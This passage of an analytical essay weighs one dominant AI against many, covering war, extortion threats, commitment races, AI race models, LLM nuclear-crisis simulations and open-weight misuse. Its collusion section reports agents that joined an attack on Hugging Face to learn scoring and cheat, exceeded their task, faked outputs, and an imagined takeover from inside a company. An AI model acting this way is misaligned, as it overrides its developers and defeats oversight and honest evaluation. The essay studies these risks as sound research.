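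Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that war among many AIs could make a single AI the safer choice, and a rough calculation shows how persistent the risk of war would have to be. Suppose a single AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned and kills everyone if it isn't, and that humans survive among many AIs until a war kills them, with the same risk every year. At 2 per cent a year, their chance of surviving falls to 36 per cent after 50 years and drops below 10 per cent after about 114. At a tenth of a per cent a year, it takes about 2,300 years to drop below 10 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would accept many AIs even at the higher risk, while someone who cares about the distant human future would accept them only if peace were lasting.

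War matters less to a pessimist who cares mainly about what happens to the stars. If a tenth of AIs are good and a tenth are rivals for resources, Forethought's formula gives five AIs an expected value of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for one. If war wasted half of all resources, the value for five would fall to 0.17, which is still higher. War would have to waste about 70 per cent of resources to reverse the comparison. This covers only waste, though, and war can also produce worse outcomes.

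### Threats and the rush to commit

In a moral trade, each side offers something the other wants, while in a threat, one side offers not to do something the other hates. An AI that wants more territory might threaten to create billions of suffering minds unless a compassionate rival hands over some galaxies. The threatening AI needn't care about suffering, as long as it knows that its rival does.

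Threats like this are worst when they target AIs with good values. Someone who wants to extort an AI that only values paperclips can threaten to destroy paperclips, which harms nobody else. To extort a kind AI, they would prepare to create what kind people most want to prevent. So the more likely it is that one of several AIs is good, the more likely it is that another has a reason to make such a threat. A single dominant AI would have no rivals to extort it or be extorted by it.

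Suppose an AI would gain 10 units if the target of its threat gives in, and lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Making the threat is worthwhile on average if the chance that the target gives in is more than one in eleven. An AI that always refuses, and can prove it, gives others no reason to threaten it. But another AI might irrevocably commit to a threat before learning this, and then carry it out.

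This is one case of a more general problem that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described in 2019 as a *commitment race*. Binding promises can prevent wars, but an AI can also bind itself to an unreasonable demand. For example, if two equally strong AIs would normally split 100 evenly, either could bind itself to fight unless it receives 80. The table shows what an AI gets in each case.

| | Rival hasn't bound itself | Rival has bound itself |
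|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't bind itself | 50 | 20 |
| AI binds itself | 80 | −100 |

Once its rival has bound itself, an AI does best to accept 20, so each AI wants to bind itself first. With these figures, it should do so if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival hasn't, and it is surest of this at the very beginning, before either has thought much. It might even refuse to look at its rival's code, because it can't give way to a commitment it doesn't know about. Inspecting each other's code would remove the danger only if both sides agreed to it before committing to anything else.

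A more careful AI could bind itself to accept any fair deal and to fight unfair ones. This works if two such AIs agree on what is fair. But if one has 70 per cent of the power and thinks shares should match power, while the other thinks they should be equal, the first will demand 70 per cent and the second 50. These demands add up to more than 100 per cent, and both AIs are bound to fight rather than accept less.

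Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, has proposed a way to make threats less harmful. An AI could change itself so that it dislikes something harmless, such as metal spheres of one exact size, as much as it dislikes suffering. Others would then threaten to make spheres instead of causing suffering, and carrying out a threat would only produce useless spheres. For this to work, those who make threats must believe that the new dislike is real, and the AI must not become more willing to give in.

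### How current models behave in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran simulated nuclear crises in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides privately assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was accidental.

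| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |

Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of the time once someone had used nuclear weapons. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a small gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

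An AI that judged these models by how they had behaved in small matters would also have made a serious mistake. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at the middle level of escalation it went beyond its announcements 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, but when a deadline was near it escalated suddenly against opponents who had learned to expect restraint.

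Payne told the models to play leaders in a crisis, and in some scenarios told them that an opportunity might not come again. The models may have escalated because leaders do so in the stories they learned from. Payne ran only 21 games, and developers have since replaced the models used. The rules also gave the players secrets and no way to enforce a promise, so both of Fearon's causes were fully present. The games don't show how AIs would behave if they could inspect each other, but they are evidence against the hope that capable models from different developers will settle their disputes by default.

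An earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models cooperated even with players who took advantage of them, and Claude adapted. So models with similar stated preferences may still bargain very differently, and agents with different bargaining habits are the most likely to misjudge each other.

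### Whether a shared future could be worse than a lifeless one

A *suffering risk* is the danger of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. People who prioritize reducing these risks consider a lifeless universe far from the worst outcome, so they judge the choice between one AI and many differently from people who mainly hope the future will contain good lives.

In a 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AIs, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that a single dominant actor looked preferable at first sight for avoiding failures to cooperate, since there would be less conflict once it had taken over. He added that the matter was probably not so simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest. Baumann's list of conditions that make vast suffering more likely includes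 weak law enforcement and deep divisions over values, both of which seem more likely among rival AIs than under a single dominant AI.

A single AI can also cause suffering. It might run huge numbers of conscious simulations for research, or use suffering minds as workers, with no other power to object. Tomasik has argued that an AI with almost the right values could be especially dangerous, because it would create minds like ours and then get something important wrong. Anyone who worries about suffering therefore has to compare the risk of threats among several AIs with the risk of cruelty or carelessness by one.

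To see what the comparison depends on, suppose that five AIs offer an expected value of 0.34 before threats and that a single AI offers 0.10. There is a 10 per cent chance that some AI carries out its threats and uses 5 per cent of all resources to create suffering. Let k be how bad a unit of resources spent on suffering is, compared with how good a unit spent on flourishing is. The value of the future with five AIs is then

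0.34 − 0.1 × 0.05 × k = 0.34 − 0.005k.

If k is 1, threats make almost no difference. Above k = 48, the single AI is better, and above k = 68, the future with five AIs is worse than a lifeless one. At k = 100, the value of the future with five AIs is −0.16. These probabilities are guesses, and if AIs were ten times less likely to carry out threats, both thresholds would be ten times higher. But for a pessimist who thinks extreme suffering matters a hundred times as much as happiness, the extra chances of good values aren't enough to justify diffusion without some confidence that AIs will rarely carry out threats.

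### Deals that leave humans out

AIs that are good at avoiding war with each other are probably also good at agreeing on what to do about humans. They could divide the world among themselves and give humans nothing, which could be as bad for the survivors as a single hostile AI. Peace among the AIs would still be good for someone who cares about how resources in space are used, because it protects the gains from having several sets of values.

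People disagree about how natural it would be for AIs to agree to take over together. AIs that could do so have an obvious reason to, and they may find each other easier to inspect and negotiate with than humans. But "all AIs against all humans" is only one possible alliance. Suppose humans hold 20 per cent of the world's resources and five AIs plan to seize them and share them equally. Each would gain 4 per cent, less whatever it lost in the fighting. The weakest of the five might worry that it would be next, since its partners would have just shown that they were willing to attack the weakest party. It might do better to warn the humans and ask for a reward.

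Some of the best evidence on collusion concerns copies of the same model. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents separate hacking exercises to do in isolation, but many found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. They relied heavily on AI tools to read this material and warn that the tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report.

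About 1,200 agents used the channel, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 already active in the channel for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The attackers' main aim was to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 21 mentioned helping the others. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, though one refused to take part.

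Wijk and colleagues found very little explicit bargaining. Agents shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and the researchers noticed no free-riding. Some agents ended their own runs early, giving up their own chance of success, to get information for the rest. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." An agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work traceable to it.

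The agents needed few of the tools strangers would need. They understood each other's compressed messages with almost no context, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Late in the week, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing keys that could prove who had written a message. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

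According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. So 1,200 running AIs came from two models and one developer, and they behaved much like a single team. This supports counting copies as one value system. It also means that if most people run the same open-weights model, they could create a large population of AIs that cooperate more easily with each other than with their users.

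Many of the agents had little to lose by being generous, however, because their tasks were impossible or they believed they had already spoiled their own score. They also shared the goal of cheating the scorer. In Payne's games, copies had opposing goals, and when Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Copies cooperate when they want the same thing, but an instruction to be rivals may be enough to set them against each other. There is no comparable evidence on whether agents from different developers would join forces so readily. If they wouldn't, diffusion makes a joint takeover harder, but it also makes it harder for AIs to keep the peace.

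The incident is also relevant to whether rival AIs could inspect each other. At least 96 of the records contained false output that agents had produced deliberately. The examples were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones, even with the developer's help and the agents' written reasoning. An AI wouldn't willingly give a rival that much.

Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagines agents hiding inside an AI company, drawing in newer models and gradually coming to run it. Other developers would matter in such a takeover because their models might not have joined.

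### Small states and human allies

In a simple voting model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison of humans with small allied states holds only for some distributions of power. Suppose the side with a majority of power wins every dispute. If two AIs hold 48 and 47 per cent and humans hold 5, any two of the three can outvote the third, so humans matter as much as either AI. If the AIs hold 60 and 35, the human 5 per cent never affects the outcome, because one AI has a majority alone. The same is true with three AIs at 40, 30 and 25, because any two AIs have a majority and no single AI gets one by adding the humans.

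Humans would need something to offer an AI ally. At first they might have a lot, since they legally own nearly everything, staff the chip factories, and in some cases control nuclear weapons. They would also be a safe ally, because they couldn't easily turn on their partner later. But each of these assets would matter less as AIs built their own factories and defences. An AI that no longer needed human help would also have no reason to return it, unless it had made a binding promise earlier. The analogy is therefore most useful as a reason for humans to get guarantees early, from AIs whose commitments someone else can enforce.

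### Legal rights and the gains from trade

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have also proposed a legal remedy. They argue that humans and misaligned AIs are, by default, in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, even though war would leave both worse off. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would change little. They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period, and each side would lose those trades if it started a war.

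Suppose an AI could seize human property worth 100 in a war that would cost it 20, for a gain of 80. If trade with humans brings it 5 a year, and it values each year's gains about 4 per cent less than the previous year's, all future trade is worth about 125, so the AI is better off keeping the peace. If trade brings only 1 a year, all future trade is worth about 25, and the AI gains more from war. The proposal therefore depends on how long humans have enough to sell.

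Salib and Goldstein think AIs could gain from trading with humans for longer than most people expect. An AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of chips might be better than any human at maintaining servers and still prefer to hire humans for it, because chips used for maintenance can't be used to find primes. Economists call this comparative advantage. Critics reply that AIs, unlike human workers, can be copied as fast as hardware allows, so there would soon be an AI to do each job for less than it costs to feed a person. They add that humans take up land and energy that AIs could use. Salib concedes that there are no guarantees, and that humans may be doomed if covering the Earth with solar panels is by far the cheapest way for AIs to get power. If trade does last, he expects humans to have a small share of an enormous economy, like South Koreans beside a much richer United States.

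For the pessimist, the law itself may be the more useful part of the proposal. AIs that trade with each other need contracts and secure property, and once they have courts to enforce these, they might keep recognising human claims too. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, although the old couldn't stop them, partly because everyone else would wonder who was next. Older AIs, overtaken by newer models, would have the same worry. A single AI doesn't offer humans this hope, since it needs no courts if it has no rivals. But strong groups have often kept strict property laws among themselves while taking what they wanted from weaker peoples, even when the strong were divided and some were allied with the weak.

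## Races and the chance of losing control

The comparison between one AI and many has so far covered what happens after humans lose control, but spreading development across more developers may also make that loss more likely. Developers who fear losing the race have a reason to skip precautions, and each extra developer adds both a rival and another place where something can go wrong.

### A race in which caution costs points

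*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

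The maximum μ sets how much talent matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping every precaution, while at μ = 8 that would make up only an eighth of the difference.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing its own safety level alone. In their first case, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. (They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since developers knew their budgets but not how hard AI would be.) Every team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Gain and loss balance when

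s = μ / (e × n).

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if μ is at least e × n. A team's gain from cutting corners doesn't depend on the number of teams, but when it has more rivals, its own carelessness is less likely to matter, so it takes less care.

In the second case, every team knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more care, the second team could gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks with each extra team.

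In the third case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases for an enmity of 0.5.

| μ | What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 83% |
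| 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 8 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | Its own capability | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 8 | Everyone's capability | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and talent matters far more than recklessness. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that danger grows as teams know more, but their formulas support this only in part. Teams that know nothing are always the safest, but at μ = 1 in the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. They acknowledge that this can happen when enmity is low.

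Less enmity always helps, but it helps much more when there are few teams. At μ = 1, if the teams have no information about capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero with two teams, but only from 90 to 80 per cent with ten.

This is awkward for the pessimist because, when teams know their relative positions, the leader can be careful without losing the race only if it has a lead, and diffusion prevents a single winner mainly by shortening that lead.

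### Whether a smaller prize makes up for more rivals

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will transform the world. If several AIs will share power instead, coming second is less of a loss, so diffusion might lower enmity even as it adds teams. But when no team knows any team's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Enmity must therefore fall by 60 per cent to offset going from two teams to five, and halve again to offset going from five to ten.

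*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or observe a moratorium. A country that wins by racing avoids catastrophe 85 per cent of the time, while a winner that paused always avoids it. A safe winner gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If two equally placed countries both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. If one of them breaks the moratorium and is then sure to win, it can expect 0.85. Reducing the winner's advantage can therefore remove the gain from breaking the moratorium, but only if W is 0.3 or less.

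Once a rival is racing, however, a country with the same payoffs does better by racing too. A country that keeps pausing and is sure to lose expects 0.85 × (1 − W), and one that joins the race expects 0.85 × (1 − W/2), which is always more. A smaller prize could therefore help to keep a pause going but might do little to stop a race that had already started.

### Where later models disagree

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side a chance. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

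exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m = 1 and a 99 per cent chance when m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a large gain in the odds. Telling everyone where they stand is riskier than leaving each side to know only its own capability when decisiveness is high, and safer when it is low.

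The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners believed they were far behind and rushed to catch up. In 1961 they learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

A pessimist who fears a single winner usually thinks that a lead of a few months could decide everything. Racing is most dangerous, and openness about capabilities does the most harm, when a race is that decisive.

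However, a closer race may sometimes be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals who can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win even by using the technology early, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on early use while it is behind, and the risk falls once it draws level. For diffusion, this would mean that helping a very hostile rival partly catch up is worse than leaving it far behind or helping it catch up fully.

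Models that vary the number of firms mostly agree with the 2013 result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes into speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also raises the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This counts against spreading chips widely, and even against dividing the leader's hardware among several equal rivals, which would otherwise be among the best ways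 to prevent a single winner.

In a crowded market, firms may race to build AGI even when they would all prefer that nobody built it. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the winner, that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. But if the others will build it regardless, a firm that stays out still loses 20 on average and gives up its chance of the prize.

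Using another recent model, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) conclude in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are strongly correlated. If so, developers who copy each other's methods would leave the pessimist with both the least variety of values among AIs and the worst race to release them.

### When nobody can get ahead

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan examines how much of the speed of a race comes from the prize. The paper models three laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field. At racing speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to serve the laboratories' joint interests, it would take 69 months and the chance would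 be about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements.

The laboratories go faster than the common rule because each counts only its own third of the danger it adds, and because each wants to come first. In the model, a month's delay reduces what a laboratory stands to gain by 0.25 per cent. Three laboratories with no prize to fight over would therefore keep delaying as long as another month lowered the cumulative danger by at least 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent. At racing speed, another month would lower it by 8.3 per cent, but the laboratories still don't wait, so the contest to come first must explain the difference.

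Removing the contest closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Gan notes that the contest's share is smaller if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, its share is still large, at 65 per cent in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. This is the best support for the reply that a smaller prize would make a race safer.

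The same model leads to an unusual argument for openness. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would share the same frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be nothing to race for. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's AI systems, so the laboratory would bear all the danger it added. The laboratories would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule.

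Actual publication falls well short of this, as Gan acknowledges. Laboratories publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals also read what they publish. Partial openness might only make the race closer, which is worse according to the 2013 model. A pessimist who wants to use Gan's result would need nearly complete openness from the leading developers, who have the most to lose from it.

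### Each project as another chance of failure

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a trailing laboratory could also lose control of a dangerous AI. If projects fail independently, each extra project raises the chance of at least one failure, just as each extra AI raised the chance that at least one would have good values.

How much this matters depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. One failure is enough if an uncontrolled AI can overpower everything else, but perhaps most projects would have to fail if the AIs that humans still control can contain it. The table compares one project with five.

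| Chance that a project loses control | One project | Five projects, one failure is enough | Five projects, at least three must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | practically 100% | 99% |

If each project will probably keep control of its AI, five projects are much safer than one, as long as a single failure isn't fatal. Optimists can therefore argue for diffusion on grounds of safety. This argument doesn't work for pessimists, because once each project is more likely than not to lose control, a majority of the five is even more likely to do so than a single project. Pessimists can still argue that there is little left to lose. If one project has a 90 per cent chance of losing control, having five raises the risk by at most 10 percentage points.

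In the lag-attack-defence model, an AI can disable its rivals when attacks are quick and defences slow. These conditions make a single winner likely, and they also mean that one uncontrolled AI could disable all the controlled ones. They give people who expect loss of control the most reason to want rivals to the leading AI, but they also make each added rival most dangerous, because it could be the one that escapes control.

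Alignment failures at different projects may be correlated. Suppose each of five projects has a 20 per cent chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 67 per cent. If all five succeed or fail together half the time, it falls to 44 per cent. Correlation also reduces the chance of getting at least one good AI, for the same reason. Anyone who treats five laboratories as independent chances of good values should therefore treat the risk of disaster from each as independent too.

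Developers may also be more careless when a loser's mistakes matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when both sides contribute to overall safety, each does less, as people do with shared goods. If both sides' contributions count equally and enmity is 0.9, each chooses 55 per cent of its earlier safety level in the simplest version of the model. In Gan's version, each laboratory adds a fixed danger of its own. Laboratories may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

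### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AIs take over these roles, people lose influence even if every AI does what its owner asks. Losses in one area make others worse, since a company with few workers can still lobby, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Eventually people might be unable to regain that influence.

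Competition drives organisations to hand decisions to AI. A bank whose staff check every loan its AI recommends might take a day to answer a customer, while a rival that lets its AI decide answers in a second. The first bank will probably stop checking or lose its customers, even if its managers value human judgement. Armies face the same pressure, and the stakes are higher.

More AI developers would probably speed this up by making AI cheaper and better. But a single developer wouldn't prevent it, because thousands of banks could rent the same model and still compete to replace their staff. The number of developers would matter more for what came afterwards. If every bank, ministry and newspaper relied on one model, power would gradually shift to a single set of values without any attack. A pessimist who expects to lose control in this way therefore has a reason, unrelated to military leads,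 to favour several developers.

### Whether rivals make each other safer

Competition can also reward caution. Forethought, arguing against merging the leading Western projects, lists some ways this might happen. Developers have a reason to examine competitors' systems and expose their faults. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise or the motive to reveal malpractice.

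The weak point seems to be whether customers can tell the difference. They will notice an assistant that deletes their files, but probably not a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, which is the failure that matters most here. Rival laboratories might notice if they could study the model closely enough, but its developer has commercial reasons not to let them.

A merger may also reduce racing less than it appears to. Teams inside a single project can still compete, and governments could limit racing between separate companies by regulation. Forethought thinks a merger would probably push China to speed up. A project that politicians had set up to beat China might also be harder to pause, even with a longer lead. Forethought judges that a single Western project wouldn't reduce the risk of an AI takeover much.

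If that is right, having several projects adds little danger, which helps the pessimist's case. But Forethought compares one project with a handful of companies that governments can regulate. Its reasoning doesn't extend to dozens of developers or to anyone who downloads a model, and a pessimist who expects regulation to fail can't rely on it even for the handful. Forethought also accepts that a country with a longer lead can go slower later, and diffusion would remove that option.

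Others hope that many weaker AIs would give humans more rounds of trial and error. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, humans didn't lose control for good, and outside investigators published an account that other developers could learn from. Competition might also slow things down, since firms in the model by Choi and colleagues sometimes delay entering the market to learn from rivals' experiments.

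Learning requires failures that people survive, and time to act on them. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a race that takes 18 months instead of 69 produces much less of it, however many accidents there are to study. Developers may also use what they learn to go faster. Stafford and colleagues found that when rivals are holding back their most dangerous technology, making it somewhat safer can tempt them to use it, which can raise the total risk.

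### What competing companies did in 2026

The heads of leading companies have described a situation much like the one in the models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with these remarks as a sign that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals did.

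In late February, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the 2013 model, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows when teams know each other's strength. One company's policy doesn't confirm the model, but Anthropic had a reputation as the most cautious of the large laboratories, so one would least expect such a change from it.

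By September, Amodei was publicly calling for companies to "pace the frontier", slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

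Those critics may be right about the companies' motives, but the companies could still be sincere about the race. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms can want industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, because a shared limit lets each of them keep up without sacrificing safety.

On 29 September, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. The controls could reduce risk in other ways, but probably not enough. In his model, even if every laboratory had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the usual share, the chance of catastrophe would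 fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that if one firm credibly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. But in Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and with a different kind of prize they might not slow down at all. He thinks a voluntary promise about speed achieves little unless it binds everyone.

### Extra developers and the chance of a halt

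Pessimists don't expect an international halt, but most would give it some chance, and diffusion might remove that chance.

*Racing to Ruin* suggests that the number of developers may matter less than people assume. In its model, two firms develop a technology that is dangerous to advance, and each can permanently stop at any time. Each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does when the danger is low, but prefers to stop if the other stops when the danger is high. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. The same argument applies to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and have a reason to follow, until the last one left also prefers to stop.

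The result fails if firms can't see or trust each other. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, it can be rational for all of them to race until disaster strikes. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, racing to disaster is the only outcome. The model of trust has only two firms, but more firms would presumably make the problem worse. If a firm is 95 per cent sure that each rival will stop, and the rivals' choices are independent, it is 81 per cent sure that four rivals will all stop and 38 per cent sure that nineteen will.

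In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Suppose that racing at full speed would raise each firm's profits by 20 per cent a year, and that safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. Keeping pace with safety then costs each firm about 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth, so both are better off doing so only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of at least 10 per cent a year. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety when it is high, and either can happen in between. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their best models, because one can build up a lead before the other responds. Each additional developer also means more unreleased models that somebody has to check.

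Most of this literature models only two players, which limits what we can learn from it about diffusion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models a race between two identical powers, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be racing.

The success of a halt probably depends on how many developers could push the frontier forward by themselves. A thousand companies running a published model don't add to that number, because they lack the hardware to train a better one, but the developers who publish such models may. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the closed laboratories stopped, others might reach the same point within a few months, provided they could keep up their pace without a leader to copy. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest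 open models, haven't signed the White House accord.

Published weights also limit what a pause could achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, an AI that has already run ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. A company that keeps such an AI to itself could switch it off in the meantime, but nobody can switch off every copy once thousands of people have downloaded it.

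## Misuse when capabilities are widely held

Developers in a race cause disasters they would have liked to avoid, but diffusion also gives capable AI to people who want to cause one. The AI is then dangerous because it does what its user asks. How much diffusion adds to this danger depends on its form. A new laboratory that keeps its model closed can still monitor how people use it, but one that publishes its weights can't.

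### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask for, block dangerous requests, close accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over copies on other people's machines, and others can remove many of the safeguards it trained into the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from July 2026, that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

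Users gain from this permanence too. They can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs access to weights.

But keeping a harmless model closed for too long is a less serious mistake than letting a developer publish a dangerous one, because a government can allow publication later but can't undo it. A developer who publishes has to judge in advance everything people might do with the model, including with tools that don't exist yet. If capability spreads through several closed laboratories instead, most mistakes can still be corrected, although each laboratory is another place from which someone could steal weights.

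### Bostrom's vulnerable world

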